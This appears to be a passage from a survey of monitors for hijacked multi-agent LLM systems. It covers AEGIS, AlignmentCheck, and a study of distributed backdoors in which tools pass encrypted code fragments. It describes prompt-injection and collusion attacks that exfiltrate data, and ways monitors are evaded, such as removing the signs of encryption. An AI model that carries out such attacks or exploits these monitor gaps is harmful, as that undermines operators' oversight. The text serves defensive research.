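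The limits cover the files an agent may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write these limits, a language model can infer them from the task description, or the operator can start from a template. AEGIS signs the list of limits and ties it to the job's ID number so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

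AEGIS runs a small program in each machine's operating system that records when the agent opens a file, makes a connection or starts another program. Every second, the program sends a signed record to a central verifier, which can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials. AEGIS also checks for cooperation between agents. For example, it can raise an alarm if one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, even though each action looks harmless by itself.

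AEGIS detected all four test attacks in each of three trials. Two of the attacks hid instructions in shared files or temporary storage, one used a compromised tool, and one used two agents to smuggle data out. Detection took about half a second, because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little text but enough for a password.

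In a controlled version of the test, AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks without its list of known injection phrases, which is off by default. It needed a different special check to catch each of the other three. Because the checks match the attacks so closely, the perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would catch a fifth kind of attack.

AEGIS raised no alarms during six honest workflows with 42 actions. Some of these workflows came close to the limits, including one that nearly used up its data allowance. But with only six workflows tested, the true share of honest workflows that set off an alarm could still be as high as 39%.

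The protection depends on how well the list is written. For the supplier check, the credit company could allow its agent to read the register, the accounts and the supplier's website, and to send its report only to the manufacturer. AEGIS would then detect if content on the website led the agent to send client data to anyone else. Like Omega's policies, it would not detect a false report. The manufacturer also couldn't install AEGIS on the credit company's machines.

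### Does each action fit the task?

A language model can make a more flexible comparison by checking each action against the user's request. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. The model receives the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so it doesn't read the hostile text that hijacked the agent.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions from the AgentDojo and AgentDrift collections. The last column of the table shows what share of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be real if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions.

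| Collection | Model running the monitor | Hijacked sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The newer model greatly reduced false alarms on AgentDojo but increased them on AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the honest sessions were deliberately hard cases. If attackers hijacked 10 of the credit company's 10,000 sessions, even a monitor that matched the best result would raise about 380 false alarms and 9 correct ones.

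The choice of honest sessions can matter as much as the choice of monitor. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on which tools an agent called and on general features such as session length. It flagged 12% of ordinary honest sessions and 39% of hard ones. At a 2% attack rate, between 4% and 12% of its alarms would be real, depending only on what share of the honest sessions were hard.

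### How early can an alarm come?

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the damage. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which several tools each added one encrypted fragment of the attacker's code to their genuine results. The agents carried on with their task as usual, and none of them held all the code. After the run, a separate program collected the fragments and, if it had all four, reassembled and ran the code.

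The researchers recorded 2,082 runs on five open models. They trained a detector to judge a run from its steps so far and set its threshold to flag about 1% of the runs that had no fragments.

| Kind of run | Number of runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | 1.1% |
| Fragments present, but the attack failed | 553 | About 80% |
| Successful attack | 428 | 99.5% |

The detector flagged almost no runs before the first fragment appeared, when there was nothing to detect. After that it reacted quickly, with a median of 12 steps left in runs that averaged 14. The attacker's code ran only after the last step, so an operator could have stopped nearly every successful attack.

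The paper counts alarms on failed attacks as false, so its false-alarm rate is 27.6% across all runs in which no attack succeeded. The 80% in the table follows from that figure. An operator would probably want those alarms, because somebody had tampered with the tools. The 1.1% rate is therefore a better guide to how often the detector would disturb legitimate work.

The warning is long only because this attack, unusually, does no harm until the agents have finished. But in session smuggling, a hijacked agent can do harm within a few messages.

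The 99.5% is also weak evidence about monitoring behaviour, because the detector recognised the encrypted text. Fragments of that text made the tools' results longer and more random than usual. A detector that saw only the latest result did about as well. Detection fell to 65% when the researchers removed the statistical signs of encryption, and to 44% when the detector also ignored the length of the results.

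Monitors that looked for bad behaviour failed because the agents behaved normally. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, flagged 92% of all runs, whether or not they were under attack. Two small language models that judged the runs without special training caught 1% and 56% of the successful attacks.

### New tools, new attacks and newer models

A monitor has to keep working as a company changes its agents and attackers change their methods. New tasks seem to cause little trouble. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained one detector on statistics of the tools' results, such as how random the text looks, and its F1 was 0.89 on both familiar and new tasks. Abbasi and colleagues also found no clear loss in performance on new tasks when the tools stayed the same.

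New tools are much harder for detectors to handle. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that reads the sequence of tool calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained their statistics-based detector in one tool environment and tested it in another. Its F1 fell to 0.65 in one direction and to 0 in the other, although it still tended to give attacked runs higher scores. Its threshold was wrong for the new environment, so an operator would have to reset it after a similar change.

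Detectors can also learn the quirks of a test instead of the signs of an attack. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on the text of AgentDojo sessions ranked a hijacked session above an honest one 99.6% of the time. It could have done this by recognising five fixed phrases that appeared in nearly all the hijacked sessions and none of the honest ones. The same kind of detector trained on AgentDrift scored 52% on that measure when tested on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing, and none of the other detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on either collection, scored 93%.

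Most published tests would not reveal such failures. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of hijacking detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Six did not report testing on a second dataset. Only one, which tested a monitor called Praetor, included attackers who adapted to the defence.

The agents in these tests are mostly out of date too. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and both Xie and colleagues and Yan and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini. Abbasi and colleagues ran one monitor on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the AgentDojo sessions it judged came from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Fernandez Arias and colleagues used more recent models, though none had more than 35 billion parameters. Newer agents may resist attacks that worked on these models, and their behaviour when they haven't been hijacked may also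 look different to a monitor.

There is little evidence on what happens when an honest company updates its agent's model. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained their detector on runs from all five of their models, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues' detector needs a separate baseline for each model, which means collecting new honest runs after every switch. A monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour would probably need new runs too, and until it had enough, it could mistake the new model's habits for a hijacking.
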